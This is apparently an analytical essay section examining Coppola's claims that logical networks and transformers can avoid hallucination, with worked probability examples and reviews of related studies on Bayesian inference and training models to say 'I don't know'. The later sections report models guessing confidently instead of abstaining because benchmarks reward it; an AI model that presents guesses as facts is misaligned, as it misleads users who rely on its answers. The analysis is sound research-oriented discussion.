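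Coppola uses this example to show that some questions require reasoning by cases, which means working out separately what follows from each possibility. He accepts that a single pass through the QBBN can't do this and that, in the worst case, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of propositions. That explains the error, but a user who sees 0.75 can't tell that the network was unable to handle the question.

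In his 2026 paper on transformers, Coppola tested belief propagation on 500 random networks with three to six propositions and one or two loops. It settled every time, and its average error was below 0.004 for each of the five network shapes. But he drew all the numbers in the networks' tables from between 0.1 and 1, so no combination of values was impossible. Logical rules make some combinations impossible. For example, an AND node can't be true if one of its premises is false, and the beach example goes wrong because it can't be both sunny and not sunny. The test therefore doesn't show how large the errors are in networks with strict rules, or with hundreds of propositions.

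### Learning from text

The synthetic examples gave the network the truth value of every proposition. Ordinary text contains only sentences, so a model that learns from it must also work out which propositions the sentences express. In March 2024, Coppola outlined a way to do this. He defines the probability of the next sentence x′, given the previous sentence x, as

P(x′ | x) ∝ Σ P(y, x′ | x, φ) · P(LF(y) | θ)

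where the sum runs over the possible parses y of x′. LF(y) is the logical form of a parse, which is the proposition or rule it expresses. The parameters φ describe how people put propositions into words, and θ contains the weights of the logical network. A parse scores highly if it fits both the grammar and the model's picture of the world.

Nobody has marked the correct parses in ordinary text, so the parses are latent variables, which are part of the model but do not appear in the data. Coppola proposes to estimate them with expectation maximization, a standard method that alternates between two steps. The program first uses its current parameters to estimate how likely each parse is, then adjusts the parameters as if those estimates were correct.

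In the sentence "Ana saw Ben with the telescope", either Ana used the telescope or Ben had it. If the grammar favours neither reading, but the logical network gives the first a probability of 0.03 and the second 0.01, the program counts the sentence as three quarters of an example of the first reading and one quarter of an example of the second. To save time, Coppola suggests considering only the few best parses of each sentence, or even just the best one, in which case the sentence would count entirely towards the first reading.

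This method can reinforce the model's mistakes. If the network assigns high probability to the false claim that Ana owns a telescope, it will parse ambiguous sentences in a way that supports the claim, and then count them as evidence for it. Taking only the best parse makes the problem worse because it discards the other reading.

Another difficulty is that text seldom includes negative examples. The synthetic data included couples who were not dating, in effect labeling which candidate statements were false, so the network could learn how often the conclusion fails to follow. In ordinary text, the absence of a sentence about Jack and Jill dating doesn't mean that they aren't. A learner that is strictly on its own wouldn't have those labels, so the experiments don't show that the QBBN can learn its rules under those conditions.

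The program would also have to discover the names of the logical language's predicates and roles, which Coppola notes are latent too. He suggests that a method for splitting broad categories into finer ones could find them. He hasn't published results for any part of this plan, and in February 2026 he still listed learning rule weights through expectation maximization as a longer-term goal.

To answer a question, the system would parse it into assumptions and questions, work out the answer in the logical network, and have a language model put the result into words. Both the parsing and the wording can introduce errors. If the network assigns a probability of 0.29 to Jack and Jill dating and the language model writes "Jack and Jill are dating", the user gets an ordinary hallucination even though the logic worked. Coppola's outline conditions the wording on the logical answer but has no step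 to check that the two agree.

### Coherence and truth

The QBBN's probabilities are coherent because P(x) + P(not x) = 1 for every question x, but they can still be very inaccurate.

Suppose somebody enters 0.9 instead of 0.6 as the probability that Jill is exciting. The network then calculates that Jack likes Jill with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.93, and that they date with probability 0.93 × 0.4 ≈ 0.37. In a large group of such couples, only 72 per cent of the men would like the women, and about 29 per cent of the couples would date, so both of the network's probabilities would be too high. No test of coherence could reveal the error, because the probabilities that he doesn't like her and that they don't date are 0.07 and 0.63, and each pair still adds up to 1.

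Coherence is still useful because it at least prevents a network from giving contradictory answers, one of which must be false. A language model, by contrast, may output that Jack likes Jill and, when the user rephrases the question, that he doesn't.

The same gap appears in pure logic. Coppola's complexity paper defines a conclusion as "true given" a set of assumptions if it holds in every situation where the assumptions hold. A valid proof therefore guarantees a true conclusion only if the assumptions are true. For example, "all birds fly" and "penguins are birds" together imply that penguins fly. The proof is short and easy to check, but its conclusion is false because the first assumption is false.

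If the knowledge base contains the wrong probability for Jill, 0.93 is still the right answer under Coppola's 2026 definition, and 0.72 would be a hallucination. An answer that is right in this sense doesn't help a user who wants to know whether Jack likes Jill.

Whether the network hallucinates also depends on whether it reports its probabilities or samples from them. To generate a description of a couple, the QBBN would sample the causes first and then the effects, and the couple would be dating in about 29 per cent of its descriptions. If it wrote such descriptions of real couples it had no evidence about, most of its claims that a couple were dating would be false. Kalai and Vempala's lower bound also applies to a logical model that samples arbitrary facts. The QBBN avoids this problem only if it reports "0.29" instead of choosing an answer.

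### Coppola's replies

Coppola's condition that the model's explanations be "sensible" partly anticipates the objection about false premises, since a sensible explanation presumably doesn't start from one. But the designer then has to make sure the premises are true, which is most of the problem of avoiding hallucination.

Coppola also argues that a knowledge base doesn't have to treat everything in it as certain. It can assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that New York City is in New York State, and a lower probability to the story that Julius Caesar escaped from pirates. He considers this an advantage over basic retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from a document that it must treat as true.

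This is an advantage when sources disagree, if the probabilities are reasonable. But expectation maximization rewards the model for predicting what texts state, so a legend that many texts repeat as fact would tend to get a high probability. Coppola doesn't describe a way to estimate how reliable a source is.

Coppola gives his fullest reply in *Statistical Parsing for Logical Information Retrieval* (2026), which describes a later version of the system. He writes that every answer comes with a proof tree tracing it through named rules to recorded facts. If the system can't find a proof, it returns a probability of 0.5, meaning "unknown". He concludes that there is "no mechanism to produce an answer without a proof", and therefore no mechanism to hallucinate.

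A proof tree helps a user find a false premise. Coppola points out that correcting or deleting a fact takes effect immediately, whereas a language model needs retraining. But somebody has to look at the proof and recognize the mistake. Suppose the knowledge base contains the rule "usually, birds fly" and the fact that Pingu, a penguin, is a bird. The later system gives "usually" a weight of 0.9, so it reports that Pingu flies with probability 0.9 and supplies a complete proof.

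A probability of 0.5 is also an unreliable sign of ignorance, because the system assigns a weight of 0.5 to rules containing "sometimes". If people who meet sometimes like each other, and Jack has met Jill, the probability that he likes her is 0.5, the same as if the system had no relevant information. A user would have to look at the proof tree to tell these cases apart.

Several unknown premises can even add up to a positive answer. The later system combines reasons with the noisy-OR formula

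P(p) = 1 − (1 − w₁P(g₁)) · … · (1 − wₙP(gₙ))

where wᵢ is the weight of a rule and P(gᵢ) the probability of its premises. Suppose that funny people are always liked and kind people are always liked, where "always" has a weight of 0.99, and that the system has no information about whether Jack is funny or kind. If it gives both premises a probability of 0.5, as its treatment of unknown propositions suggests, the probability that Jack is liked is

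1 − (1 − 0.495)² ≈ 0.74

Coppola's tests count any probability above 0.5 as "yes", so the system would output "yes" for "Jack is liked" with no facts about him. The calculation is correct if half of all people are funny and half are kind. But the 0.5 was meant to represent ignorance, and the formula uses it as a statistic.

### Reasoning backwards from a negative

The 2024 network had no separate nodes for negated statements and couldn't infer "Zeus is not a man" from "all men are mortal" and "Zeus is not mortal". The 2026 version adds NEG nodes, which link each proposition to its negation and force their probabilities to add up to 1. If mortal(Zeus) is false, backward messages lower the probability that Zeus is a man.

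This inference is as reliable as the rule behind it. Suppose the system has the rule that birds usually fly and the fact that Pingu doesn't, but no record of what kind of animal he is. It starts with a probability of 0.5 that he is a bird. The noisy-OR gives 0.1 to a bird not flying and, because the knowledge base has no other reason for flying, 1 to a non-bird not flying. The probability that Pingu is a bird therefore falls to

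0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.09

The system now assigns a 91 per cent probability to a penguin not being a bird, and it can produce an explanation for that result. Part of the error arises because the network treats the listed reasons for flying as the only ones. Adding rules for bats and bees, which also fly, will reduce the network's errors about animals that fly, but not about penguins.

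### Markov logic networks and other probabilistic logics

Other researchers had combined logic and probability long before the QBBN. Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos introduced Markov logic networks in 2006. A Markov logic network gives each logical formula i a weight wᵢ and assigns to each possible world x the probability

P(x) = exp(Σ wᵢnᵢ(x)) / Z

where nᵢ(x) is the number of instances of formula i that are true in x, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the formula "funny people are liked" has a weight of 2. Each funny person who isn't liked then makes a world e² ≈ 7.4 times less probable. A world that breaks a rule becomes unlikely but remains possible, much as in the QBBN.

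Markov logic networks allow any formula of first-order logic, including the rule about competing for the same thing. According to Coppola, this generality makes inference slow, because the networks estimate probabilities by drawing many random samples. He expects the QBBN to be much faster because it restricts its rules and uses belief propagation. This is plausible, but he hasn't published a comparison of the two methods' speed or accuracy.

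ProbLog, which Luc De Raedt and colleagues introduced in 2007, adds probabilities to the logic programming language Prolog and calculates exact answers. On the beach example, exact calculation gives 1 instead of 0.75. Coppola points out that exact inference takes a lot of computation for large knowledge bases and describes the QBBN as trading exactness for efficiency.

DeepProbLog extends ProbLog with neural networks. In one application, a neural network reads images of handwritten digits, a logic program adds the digits, and the researchers train the system as a whole. Coppola objects that such systems approximate logic and can't guarantee exact conclusions. He keeps his language model separate from the logic, which he says makes the reasoning exact, although he accepts that he can't train the two together. His objection is hard to reconcile with his comparison to ProbLog in the same paper,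 because belief propagation is itself approximate when a network has loops.

All these systems define a single probability distribution over possible worlds, so with exact inference P(x) + P(not x) = 1 holds in each of them. This coherence is not enough to prevent hallucination, since Markov logic networks had it in 2006 and did not solve the problem. The QBBN differs from the other systems by combining restricted rules with fast approximate inference, but neither affects whether the rules are true.

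### Has anyone tested it on real text?

Coppola's statistical parsing paper comes closest to such a test. It presents a grammar with 16 rules that turns simple English sentences into logical forms. For example, it translates "All men are mortal" into

always [x:e]: man(theme: x) → mortal(theme: x)

where x:e means that x can be any entity. The grammar parsed all 33 test sentences correctly, and the reasoning program gave the right answer to all 44 test questions, which covered topics such as family relations, time and negation.

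These scores are weak evidence of how the system would handle new text. Coppola developed the tests and the program together. He proposed a linguistic pattern, created a test for it with a language model's help, ran the program and fixed whatever went wrong. A perfect score therefore shows that the program handles the cases he built it for. The sentences were also short, and the system's dictionary already fixed the meaning of each word. The 44 questions had yes-or-no answers, so the test would not have revealed inaccurate probabilities that fell on the right side of 0.5.

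Coppola tested the parser and the reasoning program separately. He says it would be straightforward to connect them so that a user could supply a document and get an answer. He leaves that, and tests on open-domain text, for future work. He also hasn't compared the system's hallucination rate with a language model's.

For harder sentences, Coppola wants a language model to resolve ambiguities before the grammar parses them. GPT-4 chose the right reading of 19 out of 20 ambiguous sentences, whereas a conventional parser got 10 right. When he asked GPT-4o to produce complete parses directly, it linked only 12 per cent of words to the right part of the sentence, compared with 91 per cent for the conventional parser. He infers that language models can resolve ambiguity but that exact structure requires a grammar. He ran these experiments in spring 2025, and newer models may well do better at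 both tasks.

In a larger experiment on 100 sentences, a language model repeatedly criticized and repaired each parse. The share of words with the right link and label rose from 76 to 85 per cent. If errors were independent, only about one in five ten-word sentences would have a fully correct parse at the 85 per cent rate. Some parsing errors are harmless, but others swap the subject and object of a verb or attach a "not" to the wrong statement. The logical network would treat the resulting proposition as a fact and could build a valid proof on it.

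Coppola also proposes using language models to build the knowledge base. He argues that earlier projects to write down everyday knowledge in logical form failed because human experts were too slow and expensive. A language model can now propose logical forms, dictionary entries and grammar rules. A person currently reviews these proposals, but in the fully automated version Coppola envisages, the logical network would check them for consistency and send back any that conflict.

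In this arrangement, he calls the language model the generator and the formal system the verifier. The logical network is then a discriminative add-on, which his 2024 claim was supposed to make unnecessary. It can reject only statements that contradict something it already contains. If the knowledge base has no record of where Ana lives and the language model generates "Ana lives in Oslo", the statement will pass the check, and the network will treat it as a fact from then on.

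## Can a transformer be built to reason like that logical model?

The transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks* (March 2026), Coppola claims that transformers already perform the same kind of reasoning as the QBBN. He argues that they cannot hallucinate if they have the right weights and a knowledge base. Independent experiments show that small transformers can learn nearly exact probabilistic inference. But Coppola's formula, as printed, gives an impossible answer to his own example, and even perfect inference would not remove falsehoods from the knowledge base.

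### One layer as one round of belief propagation

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer updates these lists in two steps. In the attention step, each token gets information from other tokens. Each attention head scores how relevant every other token is to the current one, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and uses them to copy a weighted average of the other tokens' information. In the feed-forward step, a small network processes each token's list separately.

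In belief propagation, each node also alternates between two steps, gathering messages from its neighbours and combining them into a new belief. Coppola matches attention to the gathering step and the feed-forward network to the combining step. He also identifies attention with the QBBN's AND nodes and the feed-forward network with its OR nodes.

His construction uses one token for each node of the network. A token holds eight numbers: the node's current belief, which starts at 0.5, its type, its own index, a neighbour's index, and four entries of a factor table. The factor table states how strongly two linked propositions go together. Two attention heads find the node's two neighbours and copy their beliefs, m₀ and m₁. The feed-forward network then computes

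σ(logit m₀ + logit m₁) = m₀m₁ / (m₀m₁ + (1 − m₀)(1 − m₁))

where logit m = ln(m/(1 − m)) is the log-odds of m, and σ turns log-odds back into a probability.

Each layer performs one round, so evidence travels one node per layer. The chain from Coppola's 2024 experiment took 20 iterations in the backward direction, so it would need 20 layers. The construction never needs more than two heads per layer, but it combines inputs in pairs, so nodes with more than two inputs need extra layers. For a network of depth d with at most k inputs per node, Coppola gives the number of layers as d · ⌈log₂ k⌉, which is 15 when d is 5 and k is 8.

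### What the formula computes

The formula is the right way to combine independent pieces of evidence about a single proposition. Suppose the probability that a product is in stock starts at 0.5. One clue alone would raise it to 0.8, and another alone would lower it to 0.4. The corresponding odds are 4 to 1 and 2 to 3, which multiply to 8 to 3, or a probability of 0.73. Multiplying odds is equivalent to adding log-odds, a method Coppola traces to Turing and Good's codebreaking work at Bletchley Park.

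But he applies it to the couple from the QBBN, who date only if they like each other. Jack likes Jill with probability 0.8 and Jill likes Jack with probability 0.4, so the formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they date. If their feelings are independent, the correct answer is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Even if they aren't, the probability can't exceed 0.4, because the couple never date unless Jill likes Jack.

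Coppola says that the architecture provides the "and", since both beliefs must be present before the feed-forward network runs. But any function of two inputs, including "or", needs both of them, so this doesn't make the result a conjunction.

The printed formula also leaves out the factor table. In ordinary belief propagation, a neighbour's belief passes through the table before it affects the node, so a weak rule transmits less than a strong one. Without that step, if all beliefs start at 0.5, none of them ever changes, because logit 0.5 = 0 and σ(0) = 0.5. If a user sets one neighbour to 0.99 and the other stays at 0.5, the node's belief becomes 0.99, however weak or strong the rule that links them.

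The lookup has a similar problem. Coppola describes an attention score that multiplies one number from each token and is supposed to peak where the two indexes match. But if the index to match is 0.5, and the other tokens have indexes 0.25, 0.5 and 1, the token with index 1 gets the largest product.

A designer could repair both steps. Storing each index as a point on a circle makes the matching token score highest, though it takes two numbers instead of one. A large enough feed-forward network can include the factor table in its computation. So the construction needs more than Coppola's description contains, but the errors don't show that a transformer can't run belief propagation.

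### Is every transformer a Bayesian network?

Coppola's most general theorem covers transformers with any weights, including random ones, provided that their feed-forward networks use σ. He starts from the transformer and builds a graph to fit it. Each token becomes a node, each attention weight becomes the strength of a link, and the feed-forward weights w₀, w₁ and b define how a node combines its inputs:

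σ(w₀ · logit m₀ + w₁ · logit m₁ + b)

One pass through the transformer is then one round of weighted belief propagation on this graph. Coppola calls the proof "definitional" and anticipates the objection that it is trivial. He replies that the finding is that the parts match, even though nobody designed the transformer as belief propagation. The feed-forward network computes exactly the formula of an OR node, and attention gathers both inputs before the update.

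This reply doesn't answer the objection. Belief propagation is useful because, on a suitable network, it finds probabilities that follow from a distribution someone specified beforehand. Coppola derives the graph from the transformer's own computation, so there is no independent answer against which to check that computation. The theorem also applies to a transformer with random weights that outputs gibberish, so it can't explain why trained models work.

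The parts also match less closely than Coppola claims. An ordinary feed-forward network takes weighted sums of the numbers in a token's list without first converting them to log-odds, and those numbers can be values like −3 or 12, which are not probabilities. Attention weights depend on the input and differ between layers, whereas belief propagation runs all its rounds on one fixed network. Tokens can also attend to each other in both directions, but the directed links of a Bayesian network can't form cycles. Many transformers use functions other than σ, and he describes these as compatible with his account but not exact.

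He also proves a converse, that a transformer of this type can give exact answers for all inputs only if w₀ = w₁ = 1 and b = 0. This is easy to verify if the correct answer is σ(logit m₀ + logit m₁). When both beliefs are 0.5, the correct output is 0.5, so b must be 0, and varying one belief at a time shows that both weights must be 1. But that formula doesn't give the correct answer for the dating couple, so a transformer with these weights gets it wrong.

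Yang (2026), in *Transformer Architectures as Complete Bayes Processes*, proves the more careful result that transformers perform exact Bayesian inference if their internal updates satisfy a certain condition on joint probabilities. The condition is explicit, which makes the theorem easier to interpret than Coppola's, but someone still has to check whether a given trained model satisfies it.

### What Lean can verify

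Coppola describes his theorems as "formally verified against standard mathematical axioms". He wrote the proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

Lean checks that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms, but not that the definitions match their names. If a file defines "belief propagation" as the printed formula, Lean can correctly confirm that a transformer implements it, and the couple's probability of dating will still be 0.73.

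Authors can also add their own axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. A lecture from Adam Mickiewicz University's *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* teaches students to use the command `#print axioms` to distinguish a full proof from a conditional theorem. A mathematical finance library listed on Reservoir, an index of Lean packages, automates this kind of check. Each build runs an audit to confirm that the theorems the library's benchmark relies on use only three axioms, all from Lean's standard foundations. The same check would show how much of Coppola's argument Lean has proved and how much is assumed.

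### The guarantee against hallucination

Coppola concludes from the exact version of his construction that a transformer with the right weights cannot hallucinate if it runs on a fully grounded knowledge base whose network is a tree, meaning it has no loops. In a fully grounded knowledge base, a program has replaced the variables in every rule with every suitable entity, so each token stands for a definite entry.

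The guarantee comes from belief propagation, which Pearl had already shown to be exact on trees. Any program that runs the algorithm correctly has the same guarantee, and an ordinary program would usually need less computation. Its work on a tree grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In Coppola's transformer, every node is a token and attention compares every token with every other, so a knowledge base with a million nodes requires about 10¹² comparisons per head in each layer.

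The guarantee also depends on exact probabilities, which ordinary attention can only approximate. Coppola notes that the lookup converges to a single token as the scores move further apart, but with finite scores every token gets some weight. Suppose the correct neighbour's score is 10 higher than the scores of 1,000 other tokens. Together, those tokens get 1,000 · e⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.045 times the neighbour's weight, so about 4 per cent of the copied belief comes from unrelated propositions. A larger gap can make this error negligible, but not zero.

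The restriction to trees excludes many realistic knowledge bases. Coppola says that loops arise only when an entity appears in several rules or when one rule's conclusion is another's premise, and he expects this to be rare. But Ana may well appear in rules about her home, her employer and her friends, and any chain of reasoning uses one rule's conclusion as the next rule's premise. Neither always creates a loop, but loops become more likely as a knowledge base grows. In the beach trip example, one shared fact was enough to make belief propagation give 0.75 instead of 1.

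Where the guarantee holds, it covers only the probability of each proposition in the knowledge base, not free text, so parsing the question and wording the answer can still introduce falsehoods. If the knowledge base has no proposition about where Cleo lives, the system has no token for it and can't compute an answer. If the knowledge base contains a false premise about penguins, the transformer will reproduce the resulting error exactly.

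### The finite-concept argument

Coppola also argues that a language model without a knowledge base lacks the concepts that would make its answers correct or incorrect. He begins with a theorem about a machine with n internal states. Each input symbol assigns a next state to every current state, and there are only nⁿ ways to do this. With two states, for instance, a symbol can leave the state alone, swap the two, always produce the first, or always produce the second. The machine can therefore distinguish at most four kinds of symbol, however many symbols there are.

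Coppola calls each such kind a concept and concludes that a finite checker can only work with finitely many concepts. In his transformer, a concept consists of a node's type, its index and its neighbour's index. With two types and n nodes, there are 2n² concepts, or 20,000 for a network of 100 nodes, and no node uses most of them. He argues that an ungrounded language model has no finite checker, so it has no well-defined concepts and there is no fact about whether its outputs are correct. Here he describes a hallucination as a token with no corresponding concept in the knowledge base, rather than as a wrong answer, and infers that scaling can't fix it.

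The counting is correct, but it doesn't support this conclusion. A language model on a real computer also has finite memory and a finite vocabulary, so it can distinguish only finitely many inputs. The theorem doesn't separate grounded models from ungrounded ones. It shows only that a finite checker implies finitely many concepts, not that a model without a checker has no concepts. The truth of an answer also doesn't depend on what the model can check, as DeepSeek-V3's wrong birthdays for Kalai show.

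### What Coppola's experiments tested

Coppola trained a transformer with about 5,000 parameters to compute the probabilities in very small networks. He generated 20,000 networks, each with two propositions and a random factor table, and held back 2,000 for testing. The transformer's average error on the test networks was 0.000752. For one of them, the exact probabilities were 0.7349 and 0.4366, and the transformer gave 0.7338 and 0.4346.

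This is a simple task. If f₁₀ and f₁₁ are the table entries in which the first proposition is true, its probability is

(f₁₀ + f₁₁) / (f₀₀ + f₀₁ + f₁₀ + f₁₁)

so the transformer had to learn a ratio of sums of four numbers. Belief propagation needs only one round for it, which means that the experiment didn't test longer chains of reasoning. Another program also had to supply the exact probabilities as training targets, whereas a language model learns from text alone.

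Coppola takes the result to confirm that training finds the weights in his construction. But if the beliefs start at 0.5, the update as printed would return 0.5 for both propositions in the example, so the trained model must have learned something else. Coppola partly accepts this, noting that the model used a function other than σ in its feed-forward network, so its internal calculations need not match those in the proof.

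In another experiment, transformers of similar size learned to predict a single step of each of five simple Turing machines with perfect accuracy. One of these machines adds 1 to a binary number. Coppola also proves that a transformer can carry out any computation if a program runs it in a loop. It is therefore unsurprising that some set of weights can implement belief propagation, since the same is true of any other algorithm.

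Belief propagation converged in all 500 of his tests on small networks with loops, but those tests didn't use a transformer, and other researchers have found much harder cases. *Belief Propagation Neural Networks* (2020) introduced networks that generalize belief propagation with learned parameters. One test was to count the solutions of logical formulas, where some combinations of values are impossible, as in a knowledge base with strict rules. The paper reports that ordinary belief propagation has great difficulty converging on these problems, but the trained networks learned to estimate the counts accurately from a few dozen examples. On Ising models, in which many two-valued variables influence their neighbours, one version converged 1.7 times faster than belief propagation.

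*Inference in Probabilistic Graphical Models by Graph Neural Networks* (2018) reports similar results for networks that exchange messages along the links of a graph. After training on a collection of graphical models, the networks compared favourably with belief propagation on graphs with loops. A trained approximation can be better on such graphs because a network that copies belief propagation perfectly also copies its double counting.

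### Do transformers learn this kind of inference by themselves?

*How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence than Coppola's experiments. The researchers generated sequences of 16 symbols from a four-level tree, in which a hidden symbol at the top produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on. They then masked one symbol in each sequence and trained a four-layer transformer to predict it. They used about 260,000 unlabeled training sequences, so the model was on its own in the strict sense.

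Belief propagation gives the exact probability of each possible hidden symbol, and the trained transformer's probabilities came close to it. They followed the exact values less closely on random sequences unlike the training data. The transformer learned relations between neighbouring symbols first and longer-range ones later. Its attention patterns resembled the tree, with early layers combining adjacent symbols and later layers combining larger blocks.

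But the transformer may not have followed the algorithm's usual steps. Ordinary belief propagation sends messages up the tree and back down, which would take eight layers at one round per layer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues describe an idealized transformer that gets the same result in four layers by storing more information in each token. Their construction shows that exact answers don't require one layer per round, though they don't claim the trained model works exactly this way.

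They also tested models on data that broke the assumptions of their training data. For example, they trained some models on sequences without the longest-range relations, then tested them on sequences with those relations. The task was to identify the symbol at the top of the tree. These models reached the same accuracy as belief propagation with the same mistaken assumptions. So a transformer can learn to reason almost perfectly from its training data and still be wrong because those data misrepresent the world.

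*The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) uses tasks where memorizing the answers is impossible. In one, each sequence reveals a secret pairing of the numbers 1 to 20 with each other, one pair at a time, and the model has to predict the partner of the next number. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, and the model saw only 100,000 in training. In another, the model receives the rules of a random process with five hidden states, then observes the process and predicts what comes next. This second task resembles reasoning from a knowledge base, because each sequence comes with new rules.

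Transformers with about 2.7 million parameters matched the correct level of uncertainty to within roughly 0.001 bits on both tasks. For the full distributions on the hidden-state task, Agarwal and colleagues report an average KL divergence of 0.00011 and an average total variation distance of 0.018, two measures of the gap between the model's probabilities and the correct ones. By a standard inequality, a divergence that small allows a distance of at most about 0.007, so one of the figures must be wrong or use a different definition. The gap is small on either measure, but their word "exact" is too strong.

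They limit their claim to problems where a model can update its beliefs one observation at a time. Large language models face less orderly problems, and some evidence suggests they are not consistent Bayesian reasoners. When the order of the observations carries no information, a Bayesian reasoner's current forecast equals the average of the forecasts it expects to make after the next observation. *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025) cites findings that transformers systematically violate this requirement.

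### Correct probabilities and false answers

Even a transformer that met the requirement perfectly could produce falsehoods. Agarwal and colleagues restate the standard result that a model reaches the lowest possible training loss by predicting with the correct Bayesian probabilities, given the process that generated its data. In the pairing task, once the model has seen five pairs, 15 numbers remain as possible partners for the next one, and the correct prediction gives each a probability of 1/15. If the program draws one and presents it as the answer, it will be wrong 14 times out of 15.

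The same transformer can avoid the error by reporting the probabilities, as Coppola's system does, or by declining to answer when no option is likely enough. Neither requires a better inference algorithm, but a language model has to learn to put its uncertainty into words, and ordinary text contains few examples of that.

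## Can a generator learn to answer "I don't know"?

After pretraining, developers can train a language model to say "I don't know." In experiments on small models, this has cut errors by half or more, often while losing few correct answers. The effect carries over unevenly to new kinds of questions, and the leading commercial models tested in early 2026 still guessed far too often for a user who cares about errors.

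### Why guessing pays

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Suppose a test asks for the birthdays of 3,650 people about whom a model has no information. If the model guesses a date each time, it will get about ten right and about 3,640 wrong. It will still score about ten points more than an otherwise identical model that abstains.

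Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for abstaining. On the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under the grading instructions, replies that don't help the user get 3 or 4, and fair replies with problems such as hallucinations get 5 or 6, so an invented answer may score higher than an honest refusal. Developers use such scores to choose data, algorithms and models, and this practice favours models that guess.

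Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent of the questions correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini almost never abstained. It answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. By accuracy alone, o4-mini is the better model, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues then told both models to make their best guess because only correct answers would earn credit. GPT-5-mini now answered 21.8 per cent of questions correctly, compared with the other model's 20.2. Guessing gave it 5.8 more correct answers per hundred questions, but also about 56 more errors. It would therefore have been right on only about 9 per cent of the questions it had originally declined, so abstaining was sensible.

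### Putting a price on errors

The remedy that Kalai and colleagues propose is to penalize errors and to state the penalty in the prompt. They set a confidence target t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above 0 exactly when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points (the 2025 preprint misprints it as 2). A model that is 60 per cent sure of its answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should abstain. At 80 per cent it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so it should answer. Setting t = 0 removes the penalty, which gives ordinary scoring.

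The journal version by Kalai and colleagues mostly uses an equivalent rule that is easier to explain, with 1 point for a correct answer, t points for abstaining and 0 for an error. If t is 0.75, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 75 per cent likely to be correct.

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea; the American SAT exam once used them. The new element is telling the model how large the penalty is. Without that information, developers have to choose one confidence threshold for everybody, even though an invented acronym does much less harm than a wrong weight limit for a lift. A model given the threshold can adjust to it, and testers can check whether it does by asking the same questions with several thresholds. Kalai and colleagues call this property behavioral calibration. They accept that real users rarely specify a threshold.

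The rule provides an incentive, but the model still has to estimate p. If it is 80 per cent sure of answers that are right only 60 per cent of the time, it will expect to gain 0.2 points by answering but will lose 0.6 on average.

### A token for "I don't know"

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, taught models to abstain without any labelled questions. They added one new token, IDK, to the vocabulary and continued pretraining on ordinary text. When the model's favourite next word is wrong, the training target moves some probability from the correct word to the IDK token. The share that moves is

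λ = ½ · (1 − p(correct word) / p(favourite word))

Suppose the text reads "Paris is the capital of France", but the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.3. Then λ is 0.25, and the target probabilities are 0.75 for "France" and 0.25 for IDK. When the model's top prediction is correct, λ is 0, and an extra term penalizes any probability the model gives to IDK.

Since λ never exceeds one half, IDK never gets more of the target probability than the correct word on any single example. But IDK can still get the most on average across unfamiliar facts, because the correct word varies from one fact to the next. Suppose a model has to predict the birth months of strangers, and λ averages 0.4. If all twelve months are equally common, the average target is 0.05 for each month and 0.4 for IDK, so the model learns to give IDK a higher probability than any month.

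The factor λ is an imperfect measure of ignorance, because it depends only on how far the correct word's probability falls below that of the most probable word. If a model gives all twelve months the same probability and IDK a lower one, λ is 0, and the training treats whichever month comes next as a correct prediction. Many words in ordinary text are also a matter of choice, such as which fruit a character eats, and failing to predict one doesn't show that the model is ignorant of a fact. Cohen and colleagues nonetheless report that the training did not harm the models' general ability to write text.

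Researchers trained Mistral-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, on about a billion more tokens. Before this training, it answered every question on TriviaQA and got 52 per cent right. Afterwards it still got 52 per cent right, but it answered only about 20 per cent wrong, down from 48, and abstained on the rest. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, errors fell from about 65 to 6 per cent, but correct answers also fell, from 36 to 21 per cent.

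Simpler methods came fairly close. Semantic entropy, which requires no training, got 52.5 per cent of the TriviaQA questions right and about 24 per cent wrong. On PopQA, a threshold on the original model's own probabilities kept as many correct answers as the IDK token did, but produced about twice as many errors. The IDK token also needs a reasonably capable starting model. The share of correct answers fell sharply in the two smallest models Cohen and colleagues tried, which had 70 and 160 million parameters.

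A model with an IDK token strictly has no discriminative add-on, because its whole training signal comes from the text and nobody labels errors. It shows that a generator can learn to abstain without a judge, which Kalai and colleagues' theorem allows.

### Learning from the model's own drafts

A model can either answer a short question or abstain, but a biography it writes can contain ten true claims and two false ones. *LLMs can learn self-restraint through iterative self-reflection* (Piché, Milios and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies the confidence-target rule to each claim. A true claim earns 1 point, a false one loses t/(1 − t) points, and a refusal earns 0 in total.

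The ReSearch algorithm has the model write several drafts about the same person or event and split them into claims. The model rates, from 0 to 100, how well each claim agrees with sentences from the other drafts, and the average rating serves as the probability that the claim is true. It then writes new drafts from a prompt that includes the claims it considers likely. After a few rounds, the algorithm adds a refusal to the set of drafts and ranks them all by expected score.

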